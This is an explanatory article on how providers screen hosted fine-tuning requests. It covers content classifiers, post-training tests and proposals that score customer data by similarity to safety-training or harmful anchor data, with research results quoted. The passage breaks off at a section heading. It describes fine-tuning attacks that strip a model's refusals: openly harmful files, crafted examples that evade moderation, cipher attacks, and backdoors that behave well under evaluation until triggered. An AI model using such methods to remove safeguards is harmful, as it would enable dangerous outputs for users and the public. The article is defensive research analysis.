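# Screening fine-tuning requests by model and dataset similarity

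## Hosted fine-tuning and the risks of a request

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples so that it learns a particular task, tone or format. A retailer might fine-tune a model on a few hundred customer emails and its staff's replies. Many companies that want to do this lack the hardware, and the developers of most of the strongest commercial models keep the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) private. Developers and cloud companies therefore sell hosted fine-tuning, in which customers upload data and the provider trains the model and runs the resulting model for them.

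Models offered for hosted fine-tuning have usually gone through safety training, in which the developer trains them to refuse harmful prompts, mostly on examples of such prompts paired with refusals. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights again and can weaken or remove those refusals, sometimes when nobody intended it. Screening tries to predict that loss before training begins by assessing the request, which consists of one customer dataset, the base model and the training settings. Researchers have proposed screening requests by how similar the customer's data are to the data used to train the base model's refusals, or to known harmful and safe examples.

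### From upload to served model

The procedure is nearly the same across providers. In OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the customer prepares a file with one example conversation per line, each with a prompt and the answer the model should give. The file needs at least 10 examples, and OpenAI recommends starting with 50. The customer uploads the file, picks a base model and a training method, and starts a job, which takes minutes or hours. OpenAI then returns an identifier for the new model, which the customer can prompt like any other.

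According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the customer can also set the number of passes over the data, the batch size and the learning rate. Both companies let customers fine-tune a previously fine-tuned model, so the base model in a request may already have lost some of its refusals.

Some of these services are closing. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to organisations new to fine-tuning, and on July 2 to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until January 6, 2027, and the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 go offline with their base models on January 14. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, plans to let existing customers train GPT-4.1 until at least April 2027 and run the resulting models until October 2027. For other customers, training is set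 to end when the base model retires in October 2026. In May 2026, Microsoft also listed four open-weight models in preview, including Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

*Submit a model customization job for fine-tuning*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, still described the steps for a fine-tuning job on its Bedrock service in August 2026. Google Cloud documented supervised tuning of its Gemini models in December 2025. There is less evidence for the months since then. Tessl, a software company, wrote on its blog after OpenAI's announcement that Google still offered Gemini tuning and that Anthropic's Claude could still be fine-tuned through Bedrock.

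### Who answers for the result

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a protected training procedure, argues that hosting makes the provider responsible for safety, because the provider runs the model and delivers its answers. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which addresses the same problem, says the provider is fully responsible. Both papers warn that the provider could be legally liable for harmful outputs.

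AWS takes a different position. Under its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers are responsible for the data they and their users submit and for the model's output. The two positions are compatible because a contract can settle who is responsible without giving the customer any control over the system. The provider can inspect every file, alter the training run and switch the model off. An honest customer can also test the finished model for safety, but a malicious one has no reason to, and the provider's servers would be producing the harmful answers.

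### Openly harmful, disguised and ordinary data

The usual measure of damage is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers harmfully. Yi and colleagues put 1,000 such prompts to each model and had a second model, Llama Guard, mark the answers. If it marks 349 answers as unsafe, the rate is 34.9%. (They and others call this the harmful score.)

The most obvious danger is a file of openly harmful examples. A 2024 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes researchers fine-tuning two models on such data, one of them through OpenAI's paid service. Ten examples, at a cost of $0.20, overrode many of the models' safeguards. The tuned model also became more likely to comply with requests for bomb-making instructions and malware, though the training data contained neither. Stanford HAI interprets this as the training broadly removing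 the guardrails on what the model could already do, rather than adding new bad behaviour. Ten examples is also the minimum that OpenAI and Microsoft accept in a file. Microsoft tells customers that so few examples will not noticeably influence a model's responses. This is poor guidance on safety, though it may be fair advice about learning a task.

In two studies, models fine-tuned on files that were 95% harmless answered at least a fifth of harmful prompts. Yi and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 examples, most of them from a sentiment-classification task, and varied the harmful share. The attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts the model answered, was 34.9% with 50 harmful examples and 51.0% with 100, and rose only to 53.8% with 250. Accuracy on the sentiment task stayed near 94% throughout, so a customer who tested only the task would not have noticed the change.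 In a different set-up, also with 1,000 examples, Liu and colleagues measured attack success rates of 21.0% with 50 harmful examples and 27.6% with 100.

A malicious customer can also disguise the data so that no single example looks harmful. Stanford HAI reports that 10 to 100 crafted examples removed the safeguards, and moderation tools flagged none of them. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns of a harder case, in which the dataset looks harmless and the fine-tuned model behaves well under evaluation but misbehaves when given a trigger known only to the attacker.

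Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals when no attacker is involved. Benign degradation is a loss of refusals after fine-tuning on data with no harmful content. Qi and colleagues reported it in their 2024 paper *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, which covers the same experiments that the Stanford brief describes. They also trained models on popular, harmless instruction datasets and found weaker refusals, though the loss was smaller than with harmful data.

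Later researchers have treated the effect as established. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) cites three further papers for it and gives the usual explanation, that fine-tuning optimises performance on the customer's task and nothing in the objective maintains safety. The size of the effect is less certain. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 examples, none of them harmful, the attack success rate afterwards was 15.1%. That figure includes any harmful requests the model already answered before training, so the degradation in that test was at most 15.1 percentage points. The cipher paper attributes a much higher figure to Qi and colleagues, 80.8% compliance after only 10 "benign" examples. In the Stanford brief, the tests of about that size used harmful and crafted data, so the 80.8% probably comes from the crafted examples and should not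 be read as the rate for ordinary data such as a retailer's emails.

### Before, during and after training

A provider can screen a request before training by examining the dataset and deciding what to do with it. Liu and colleagues count filtering a customer's examples as part of the fine-tuning stage and reserve the earliest stage for hardening the base model before any customer arrives. For screening, the start of the training run is a more useful boundary, because until then the provider can still decline the job or send it somewhere else.

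The provider can change the training procedure. The simplest change is to mix safety examples into the customer's data. In tests by Yi and colleagues, this held the attack success rate to 3.1% when 5% of the file was harmful, but the rate reached 37.5% when a quarter was. Their own method checks at each step whether the update for the customer's task works against the safety objective, and removes the conflicting part if it does. It kept the rate between 3.3% and 4.4% over the same range. Yi and colleagues were testing their own method, but the results suggest that a provider with doubts about a request has an alternative to refusing it.

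After training, the provider can test the model before releasing it and can monitor prompts and answers once it is in use. The cipher paper tested one such monitor, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and reports over 99% accuracy in detecting harmful prompts written in cipher. Monitoring continues for as long as the model runs, whereas a screen runs once per fine-tuning request. The screen's disadvantage is that it has to judge the model before it has been trained.

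### What providers check now

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* gives the fullest account. Before training, an automatic check scans the training file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure. After training, a second check simulates conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if the rate of harmful answers is too high. Customers cannot change the thresholds for the covered OpenAI models, and Microsoft does not charge for a run that fails either check.

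OpenAI also screens the file. A customer's post on its developer forum, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, quotes a rejection notice that gives the reason as "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or an attempt to create outputs that do. The wording suggests that OpenAI limits the amount of flagged material, though this customer had found nothing flagged when running the same examples through OpenAI's public moderation tool. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* likewise says that providers run classifiers over the dataset and reject it if the classifiers flag too much.

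Once a job finishes, OpenAI assesses the model in 13 categories, including illicit advice, propaganda and instructions for self-harm, and blocks it if it misses the pass threshold in any of them. A thread title from early 2026 on the OpenAI Developer Community forum mentions a stage of this assessment labeled "refusals_v3", so OpenAI probably tests directly whether a model has stopped refusing requests it should refuse. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft states in these guides how much flagged material they allow.

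The other providers disclose less. AWS does not describe any content check of the training file in its instructions for submitting a job. In April 2026, AWS wrote that it might run classifiers on the use of fine-tuned models, but this sentence is missing from the November edition for its European cloud. In *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic claimed that its fine-tuning technique preserves the low risk of harmful outputs but did not explain how.

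No provider appears to have reported using a similarity score to screen requests, though one could be doing so without announcing it. The checks that OpenAI and Microsoft describe are content classifiers before training and behavioural tests after it.

### Why a content classifier misses benign degradation

A content classifier scores a piece of text for each category of harm. The provider compares each score with a threshold and counts the examples that exceed it. A sample training file in OpenAI's guide shows the limits of this method. It contains questions about the weather in American cities, each paired with a call to a weather function. Nothing in it is violent, hateful or illicit, so none of the examples exceed the threshold. Lowering the threshold would not help unless it were low enough to flag questions about the weather.

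The quantity the provider wants to know is a different one. Write M for the base model, D for the dataset and h for the training settings. Then

loss of safety = (attack success rate of M after training on D with settings h) − (attack success rate of M).

The classifier's count depends only on D, so it is the same whether the base model's refusals are robust or fragile, and whether training makes one gentle pass over the data or ten aggressive ones. If a harmless file weakens one model and leaves another intact, inspecting the text alone cannot distinguish the two cases. The test after training measures the right thing, within the range of its prompts, but by then the provider has already used the compute for the whole run.

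A score meant to predict benign degradation therefore has to depend on the base model, and researchers usually use the model's representations for this. As a model processes a text, each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The last token's vector can contain information from all the tokens before it, so researchers often use it to represent the whole text. For "What is the weather in Boston?" it would be the few thousand numbers that one layer produces at the question mark. Another base model would produce different numbers for the same question.

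To compare two representations, researchers commonly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

If the vectors had two numbers instead of thousands, they might be a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3). Their dot product a · b is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, which means they point in nearly the same direction. The cosine of (3, 4) and (−4, 3) is 0, which means they are unrelated, and the cosine of two vectors pointing in exactly opposite directions is −1.

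Values from real models can be much less clear-cut. Yi and colleagues applied the same formula to gradients, the directions in which training would push the weights, and compared the customer's data with a set of safety examples. The cosine was 0.02 for a harmless file and −0.16 for a wholly harmful one. The harmful file scored lower, as it should, but the gap is small. Harmless files can also weaken refusals, so a value near zero is not enough to clear a request, although Yi and colleagues interpreted the 0.02 as showing no conflict with safety. The result depends heavily on what the customer's data are compared with, and one proposal is to use the base model's own safety-training data.

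## Similarity between customer data and safety-training data

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) propose that a provider compare each customer's dataset with the examples that taught the base model to refuse. They expect fine-tuning to erase more of the model's refusals when the two datasets are more similar. A provider with several base models, each with its own safety-training data, could then fine-tune the one whose safety data are least similar to the customer's data.

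The paper circulated as a preprint in 2025 and appeared at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026. In the preprint, providers could reject a risky request or route it to a base model with less similar safety data. The ACL version no longer mentions rejection and describes only flagging risky base models and choosing a better one. It also adds measurements taken during training, a statement of limitations and a fifth model, Qwen3 0.6B. The results for the other four models are unchanged.

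### How the score works

The comparison uses a reference model that has had no safety training. Hsiung and colleagues made it by tuning the pre-trained version of Llama 2 on UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, so that it could follow instructions but had never seen the refusal examples. They ran every text through this model and took the final layer's representation of the last token, written f(text) below.

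Let the customer's examples be x₁ to xₙ. The similarity of one safety example z to the customer's dataset is its average cosine with all of them:

s(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(f(xᵢ), f(z)).

Hsiung and colleagues used s(z) to build different safety-training sets from one pool of about 7,700 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal. The prompts come from BeaverTails, a public dataset. One is a question about how people get high using model glue, paired with a refusal that includes suggestions for where to find help with addiction. For each customer task, they ranked the pool by s(z) and took the 1,000 highest-scoring examples as a high-similarity set and the 1,000 lowest as a low-similarity set. They also drew 1,000 examples at random for comparison, then repeated the procedure with sets of 5,000.

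The high-similarity and low-similarity sets of 5,000 examples must overlap because both come from a pool of 7,700. They share more than 2,200 examples, over two fifths of each set. The sets of 1,000 do not overlap.

### Reducing the comparison to two mean vectors

To score a whole request, the provider can average over the safety examples too. If the safety-training data are z₁ to zₘ, the score is the average cosine over all pairs:

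score = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(f(xᵢ), f(zⱼ)).

With 1,000 customer examples and 7,700 safety examples, that is 7.7 million cosines, but there is a shortcut. Divide each representation by its own length, giving uᵢ = f(xᵢ)/‖f(xᵢ)‖ for the customer's examples and vⱼ = f(zⱼ)/‖f(zⱼ)‖ for the safety examples. All these vectors have length 1, so the cosine of a pair is simply uᵢ · vⱼ. Because the dot product of two sums is the sum of all the pairwise dot products,

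(1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ · vⱼ = ((1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ) · ((1/m) Σⱼ vⱼ).

The score is therefore the dot product of two mean vectors, one for the customer's data and one for the base model's safety data. A provider can calculate the safety-data vector once and reuse it for every request.

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers and the customer's mean is (0.6, 0.3). Base model A's safety data have the mean (0.7, 0.2), and base model B's have (0.1, 0.8). The scores are

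A: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48
B: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.30

The provider would choose B, which has the lower score (0.30, compared with 0.48). The calculation doesn't show that 0.30 is safe.

The derivation also shows two weaknesses. First, a small group of unusual examples barely changes the mean. If 950 of a customer's 1,000 examples have an average cosine of 0.20 with the safety data and the other 50 have 0.80, the score is 0.23. Yet in tests by Yi and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, 50 harmful examples in a file of 1,000 did serious damage.

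The score also depends on how varied each dataset is, because vectors that point in different directions have a shorter average. For example, a safety set with two examples, (1, 0) and (0, 1), has a mean of (0.5, 0.5). An exact copy of this set scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, the same as a customer dataset whose examples are all (1, 0), even though that dataset matches only half of the safety set.

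### The experiments

Hsiung and colleagues worked with pre-trained versions of Llama-2 7B and 13B and Gemma-2 2B and 9B, adding Qwen3 0.6B for the ACL version. They trained each on 52,000 UltraChat conversations together with one of the safety sets, which produced base models that differed only in their safety data. They then fine-tuned these on four datasets standing in for customers' files:

- Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers.
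- SAMSum, which consists of chat dialogues with summaries.
- Pure Bad, which is openly harmful.
- List, which the authors class as harmful too. It appears to be the group of list-format Alpaca examples in their appendix, such as a request for three tips for staying healthy, so the label probably reflects its effect on safety and not its content.

The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, on harmful prompts from the HEx-PHI benchmark. It covers the two harmless datasets, with safety sets of 5,000 and no added defence. The high and low figures before fine-tuning are averages over the base models built for the four tasks.

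| Model | When measured | Whole pool | High similarity | Random | Low similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Before | 3.33 | 7.00 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| | After Alpaca | 32.33 | 44.67 | 41.33 | 39.67 |
| | After SAMSum | 29.67 | 39.00 | 36.67 | 35.67 |
| Llama-2 13B | Before | 9.00 | 16.67 | 11.33 | 10.33 |
| | After Alpaca | 38.00 | 52.84 | 53.33 | 48.67 |
| | After SAMSum | 53.33 | 80.33 | 76.33 | 70.00 |
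| Gemma-2 2B | Before | 20.67 | 32.33 | 24.00 | 23.33 |
| | After Alpaca | 65.67 | 76.00 | 71.00 | 68.00 |
| | After SAMSum | 71.67 | 81.67 | 79.67 | 76.67 |
| Gemma-2 9B | Before | 8.33 | 15.67 | 10.67 | 10.33 |
| | After Alpaca | 63.00 | 65.67 | 66.33 | 62.33 |
| | After SAMSum | 52.33 | 64.67 | 63.67 | 58.33 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Before | 11.0 | 11.5 | 9.3 | 12.3 |
| | After Alpaca | 71.3 | 72.7 | 73.7 | 70.3 |
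| | After SAMSum | 46.0 | 53.7 | 51.3 | 49.3 |

### Low-similarity models usually end safer

The low-similarity model had a lower attack success rate than the high-similarity one in every row of this table, and in 35 of the 36 comparisons without an added defence across all four datasets and both sizes of safety set. On harmless data, the gap ranged from 1.3 to 20 percentage points, with a median of 5. The paper's abstract gives the benefit as up to 10.33%, which matches Llama-2 13B on SAMSum, where the rate fell from 80.33% to 70.00%.

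The low-similarity model answered more harmful prompts than the high-similarity model in only one comparison, which used openly harmful data. After Llama-2 7B was fine-tuned on Pure Bad, the high-similarity model with 5,000 safety examples answered 67.00% of the harmful prompts and the low-similarity model answered 69.67%. With 1,000 safety examples, the rates were almost equal, at 76.67% and 76.33%. Hsiung and colleagues' claim that low similarity consistently gave lower rates on both harmful and benign data is therefore slightly too strong.

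Any single gap of a few points could be noise. Nearly all the rates are multiples of a third of a point, which fits a test of 300 prompts, where three points equal nine answers. At that size, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, before allowing for differences between training runs. The tables give one value per setting and no measure of spread. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, also warn that fine-tuning makes safety evaluations less consistent. Still, 35 of the 36 results go in the same direction, which is hard to attribute to chance.

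The random sets fit less well with the theory that more similarity means more damage. Under that theory, their results should fall between those of the high- and low-similarity sets. They did on SAMSum, for every model and both sizes. On Alpaca, the random set gave the worst result in six of nine comparisons. For Llama-2 7B with 1,000 safety examples, the rates were 48.33% for high similarity, 56.33% for random and 45.33% for low. Alpaca is the broader of the two harmless datasets, so a mean vector may describe it less well, but nobody has tested this.

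### Some models were less safe before fine-tuning

High-similarity models often refused harmful prompts less reliably even before fine-tuning on customer data. At that stage, Llama-2 13B answered 16.67% of harmful prompts with 5,000 high-similarity safety examples and 10.33% with 5,000 low-similarity ones. For Gemma-2 2B, the rates were 32.33% and 23.33%. Some of the gap after fine-tuning therefore existed before it.

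The advantage of low similarity looks weaker when measured by the loss of safety instead of the final rate. For Llama-2 13B on SAMSum, the high-similarity model lost 80.33 − 16.67 = 63.66 points and the low-similarity model lost 70.00 − 10.33 = 59.67, which reduces the 10.33-point benefit to about 4. On Alpaca, the high-similarity model lost less, at 36.17 points compared with 38.34. Across the 36 comparisons without a defence, the low-similarity model lost less in 21, lost more in 14 and tied in one. These figures are approximate because the starting rates are averages over four tasks. Also, a model that starts out less safe has less safety to lose.

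A provider cares about the final rate, so a base model that starts safer and stays safer is still the better choice. But the provider can measure a base model's initial safety by testing it, so the similarity score is useful only if it predicts something the test does not. Llama-2 7B gives the best evidence that it does. Its high- and low-similarity versions started within half a point of each other, but after fine-tuning on harmless data, the low-similarity versions were 3.0 to 7.3 points safer. Qwen3 0.6B also supports this, because its low-similarity version started slightly less safe but finished 2.4 points safer on Alpaca and 4.4 points safer on SAMSum.

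It is unclear why high-similarity data produced weaker refusals at the start. Hsiung and colleagues found that similarity scores are bunched together in the high-similarity sets and more spread out in the low-similarity sets. A high-similarity set might therefore cover a narrower range of harmful requests. If so, similarity to the customer's data is only part of the explanation, because the experiments also compare narrow safety training with broad safety training.

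### More safety data often matters more than less similar data

Training on the whole pool of 7,700 examples often produced a safer model than training on the least similar 5,000. The whole-pool model ended safer in eight of ten comparisons on harmless data, but in only three of ten on Pure Bad and List. The largest difference on harmless data was for Llama-2 13B on SAMSum, at 53.33% for the whole-pool model and 70.00% for the low-similarity model (lower is safer).

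This comparison also tests the routing rule on a small scale. The low-similarity set contains the examples with the lowest values of s(z), so its average similarity to the customer's data must be lower than the whole pool's. A provider that had both models and chose by the score would always pick the low-similarity one. In eight of the ten comparisons on harmless data, that choice would have given the customer the less safe model.

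The whole pool contains the low-similarity set plus the roughly 2,700 examples most like the customer's data. Adding those examples usually helped, so the results don't give developers a reason to remove safety examples that resemble likely customer tasks. The results also suggest that providers should compare base models by similarity only after accounting for how much safety training each has had.

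Models with more safety data usually had lower attack success rates, but Gemma-2 9B fine-tuned on Pure Bad was an exception. Its attack success rates were 49% to 54% with 1,000 safety examples and 85% to 89% with 5,000. This difference is much larger than any effect of similarity in the tables.

### The remaining harm, and two training defences

Even with the best choice of safety data, fine-tuning made the models far less safe. With the low-similarity set of 5,000 safety examples, Llama-2 7B answered 6.67% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning and 35.67% after fine-tuning on SAMSum. The latter was the lowest rate for any low-similarity model after fine-tuning on harmless data without an added defence. The highest was 77.67%, for Gemma-2 9B with 1,000 safety examples after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

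Another paper, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), reached a similar result by selecting the customer's data instead of the safety data. It ranked Alpaca examples by how strongly their gradients conflicted with safety. In one setting, the attack success rate on HEx-PHI was 83.00% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples and 54.20% after fine-tuning on the 100 least conflicting ones. Selecting the least conflicting examples reduced the damage considerably, but the rate stayed above 52% in every setting tested, and a model that answers more than half of harmful prompts is still unsafe to release.

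Hsiung and colleagues also tried two defences while fine-tuning Llama-2 7B. SafeInstr mixes extra safety examples into the customer's data. These examples equalled 3% of the harmless datasets and 10% of the harmful ones. BEA (backdoor enhanced alignment) uses safety examples that contain a secret trigger. The model learns to associate the trigger with safe answers, so it is less likely to comply with harmful prompts when the trigger is in use. The BEA examples equalled 1% of the harmless datasets and 10% of the harmful ones.

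The defences usually reduced the rate much more than the choice of safety data did. On SAMSum with 5,000 safety examples, switching from high to low similarity reduced the rate from 39.00% to 35.67%. Adding SafeInstr reduced it to 4.33% for the high-similarity model and 2.00% for the low-similarity model. On Alpaca, BEA reduced the high-similarity rate from 44.67% to 14.67% and the low-similarity rate from 39.67% to 5.67%.

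The low-similarity model was safer in all 16 comparisons with a defence, so a provider that already uses a defence might still benefit from choosing its base model by similarity. But some of the defended results are strange. After fine-tuning on List with BEA, a model with no safety training answered only 14.00% of harmful prompts, against 53.67% for the model trained on the whole safety pool. Since safety training can look harmful in one setting, small differences between the other defended results deserve little weight.

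### Why similar data might erase refusals

Hsiung and colleagues propose that safety training stores refusal behaviour in particular internal representations. In their account, if a customer's data produce similar representations, the model processes both kinds of data with many of the same weights, and fine-tuning mostly changes those weights. Because the changes serve only the customer's task, they gradually overwrite the refusal behaviour.

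To test this, they repeatedly measured the attack success rate of three versions of Llama-2 7B during training on Pure Bad, using safety sets of 1,000 examples. All three versions started between 21% and 22%. After five training steps, the rate was 73.33% for high similarity and 70.33% for both random and low similarity. After 15 steps, it was 83.33% for high similarity and 78.00% for low similarity, and by step 20 the rates were 82.00% and 79.00%.

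The high-similarity model degraded slightly faster, as the explanation predicts. But all three versions lost about 50 points in the first five steps, and similarity accounted for only 3 of them. In the main results for the same setting, the final rates are 76.67%, 76.33% and 76.33%, so the small differences either disappeared by the end or varied between runs. The test also measures only answers, not which weights changed, so it cannot distinguish overwriting from other causes.

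*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists similarity to safety data as one of several explanations for why fine-tuning can make a model less safe. Others are that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, or that fine-tuning moves the weights out of a region in which the model stays safe.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue more directly that overlap in the data cannot fully explain why tasks that look alike have very different effects on safety. In their theory, safety depends on a small number of directions in the space of weights. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task may begin at right angles to those directions and appear harmless. As training continues, the curvature of the task's objective bends its path towards them. Under the theory's assumptions, the loss of safety early in training grows at least in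 proportion to

λγ²t⁴,

where t is training time, λ measures how sharply safety falls along the sensitive directions, and γ measures how strongly the task bends training towards them. Doubling the training time would multiply this term by 16.

The theory does not directly contradict the results of Hsiung and colleagues, because its directions are changes to weights, whereas they compare representations of texts. It also relies on idealised assumptions, including a base model that already performs every safety skill perfectly. Its warning still applies to a screen that measures everything before training. The similarity score, like a content classifier's count, ignores the training settings. If Springer and colleagues are right, a low score could be reassuring for a short training run but misleading for a long one.

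### The routing proposal

Hsiung and colleagues illustrate routing with a diagram in which a provider calculates the similarity between a customer's dataset and the safety-training data of five hypothetical candidate models. The provider ranks the models by risk and fine-tunes Model 4, which has the lowest score. Hsiung and colleagues don't test this procedure on a pool of real models in either the preprint or the ACL version, and they don't give a threshold above which a request is too risky.

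The experiments vary the safety data while holding fixed the customer's data and the model's architecture and earlier training. This is some evidence for choosing between two versions of one model. To reject a request, however, a provider has to know that one customer's file would damage a given base model more than another's would. The tables don't compare the damage done by files with higher and lower scores. The ACL version no longer proposes rejecting requests, which brings the proposal closer to the evidence.

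Real base models also differ in many ways besides their safety data. With low-similarity safety-training sets of 5,000 examples, attack success rates after fine-tuning on Alpaca ranged from 39.67% for Llama-2 7B to 70.3% for Qwen3 0.6B. Llama-2 7B with high-similarity data had a rate of 44.67%, lower than the low-similarity version of any other model tested. A provider that ranked these models by similarity alone could easily choose a less safe one.

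The scores may not be comparable between models. Hsiung and colleagues plot cosines on a scale from 0 to 0.8 for Llama-2 7B, from 0.2 to 1 for Gemma-2 9B and from −0.4 to 1 for Qwen3 0.6B, so a cosine of 0.5 may be high for one family and ordinary for another. Using a single reference model for the whole pool would put the scores on one scale, but they would reflect how that model represents the texts, and the base models might represent them differently. Hsiung and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that another layer or prompt could change the similarities.

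Customers would also want to know whether a different base model performs their task equally well. According to the diagram, the selected model performs better, but the tables show little consistent difference between high and low similarity. For Llama-2 7B with 5,000 safety examples, an automatic judge gave the models 6.89 and 6.78 out of 10 after fine-tuning on Alpaca. After fine-tuning on SAMSum, their summaries scored 50.31% and 50.09% for overlap with human-written ones. These comparisons are between versions of one model, so a customer moved to a different model family could see a much larger gain or loss.

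### Who has the safety-training data

The score requires the examples used to train the base model to refuse. A developer that hosts its own models has them, and Hsiung and colleagues name OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that could use the method. A cloud company that hosts other developers' models usually lacks them. For example, Microsoft can download the weights of Llama 3.3 70B and offer to fine-tune the model, but the weights do not include Meta's safety data. *GR-SAP* (2026), which proposes a way to preserve refusals during fine-tuning, notes that developers rarely disclose their safety data even when they publish the weights.

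Hsiung and colleagues had the same problem, so in these experiments they used an imitation of Meta's safety-trained Llama 2, built from UltraChat and BeaverTails. They warn that it may not reflect commercial safety training, which has several private stages. Some of those stages use human preferences between answers instead of a fixed refusal for each prompt, so even a developer with all the data would have to decide which parts to compare with the customer's file.

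The mean-vector calculation could partly solve this problem. A developer could give the host the mean vector of its safety data and the reference model that produced it, without sharing any examples. The host would then calculate the mean vector of the customer's data and take the dot product of the two. No developer appears to have offered this. The vector would still reveal something about the safety data, which Hsiung and colleagues want developers to keep private so that attackers can't imitate it.

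A host could also generate a substitute for the original safety data. *GR-SAP* had the model itself produce safety examples, then mixed them into its fine-tuning data. These examples preserved refusals better than an open-source safety dataset did. They are therefore a plausible stand-in for the originals, but *GR-SAP* tested their value for training. Examples that work well for training could still have a different mean from the original data, which would change the similarity score.

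Many defences need much less. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yi et al., 2025), which presents SafeGrad, assumes only that the provider has a small, trusted set of harmful prompts with safe answers, which any provider could assemble. A similarity score based on such a set would measure how close the customer's file is to harmful requests or refusals in general, and would not depend on the particular base model's training data.

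## Similarity to harmful and safe examples

A provider without the base model's safety-training data can compare a customer's file with an anchor set, a small fixed collection of harmful or safe examples. A harmful example might be a request for burglary help followed by a full answer, and the matching safe example would be the same request followed by a refusal. Most methods that use anchor sets score each training example separately, so the provider can remove the highest-scoring ones and train on the rest.

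Researchers test the scores in two ways. In a selection test, they fine-tune a model on only the highest-scoring examples and check whether it becomes less safe than a model fine-tuned on random ones. In a removal test, they remove the highest-scoring examples and fine-tune on the rest, which is much closer to what a provider would do.

### Similarity of representations

He, Xia and Henderson (2024) introduced the approach in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, where they looked for the harmless-looking examples that cause benign degradation. Their main base model was Llama-2-7B-Chat, which answered none of their 520 harmful test prompts before fine-tuning. They used two datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. Dolly contains about 15,000 instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. They used keyword searches to remove openly harmful examples and refusals.

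One study started with 10 harmful anchor examples, all about illegal activities, and selected the examples whose last-token representations had the highest cosine similarity to each anchor's. It then fine-tuned the model on 100 of the selected examples. With Alpaca, the attack success rate averaged 71.0% over five runs, compared with 13.0% for 100 random examples and 65.8% for 100 openly harmful ones. With Dolly, the rates were 31.8% for the selected examples and 8.2% for random ones. Many of the most damaging examples were lists, bullet points or maths problems, which contain nothing for a content classifier to flag.

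### Similarity of gradients

He and colleagues also compared gradients. The gradient of an example is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the model, that describe how the model's error on that example would change if the weight increased slightly. Training reduces the error by moving the weights in the opposite direction from the gradient, so the gradient shows how a training step on that example would change the model.

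Two texts about different subjects can have similar gradients. Let g(z) be the gradient of a customer's example z, g(a) the gradient of a harmful anchor a, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. After one small step on z,

reduction in error on a ≈ η g(z) · g(a).

Suppose the model has only two weights, with g(z) = (1, 2), g(a) = (2, 1) and η = 0.01. The dot product is 4, so the error on the harmful anchor falls by about 0.04. The model has become slightly more likely to give the harmful answer, although it trained on something else. If g(z) were (1, −2), the dot product would be 0 and the step would leave the error on the anchor almost unchanged.

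He et al. scaled the gradients to the same magnitude because unscaled gradients favoured short answers. They also used only the first 10 tokens of each answer, since these usually show whether a model is refusing.

### Why the score subtracts similarity to safe examples

With harmful anchors alone, the gradient score failed. The examples it ranked as least risky did more damage than those it ranked as most risky. He and colleagues then added safe anchors, which paired the same harmful prompts with safe answers, and changed the score to

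score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe,

where g_harm and g_safe are the average gradients of the two anchor sets. The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, after fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scoring or 100 lowest-scoring examples.

| Dataset | Anchors | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Harmful only | 46.6 | 53.1 |
| Alpaca | Harmful and safe | 66.5 | 3.8 |
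| Dolly | Harmful only | 4.9 | 47.9 |
| Dolly | Harmful and safe | 53.3 | 17.5 |

The two-sided score works better because a harmful answer and a refusal to the same prompt share features such as subject and language. An example can resemble the harmful anchors for those reasons alone. The score equals g(z) · (g_harm − g_safe), so whatever the two sets share cancels out.

For example, let g_harm = (5, 1) and g_safe = (5, −1), where the first number reflects the shared subject and the second reflects whether the model complies. A customer's example with gradient (1, 0) has a one-sided score of 5, and one with gradient (0, 1) has a score of 1. Their two-sided scores are 0 and 2, so the second example, which pushes the model towards complying, now ranks higher.

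A low two-sided score still does not guarantee that an example is safe. On Dolly, the 100 lowest-scoring examples led to a rate of 17.5%, compared with 8.2% for random examples, although both figures varied considerably between runs.

### Anchors taken from the customer's file

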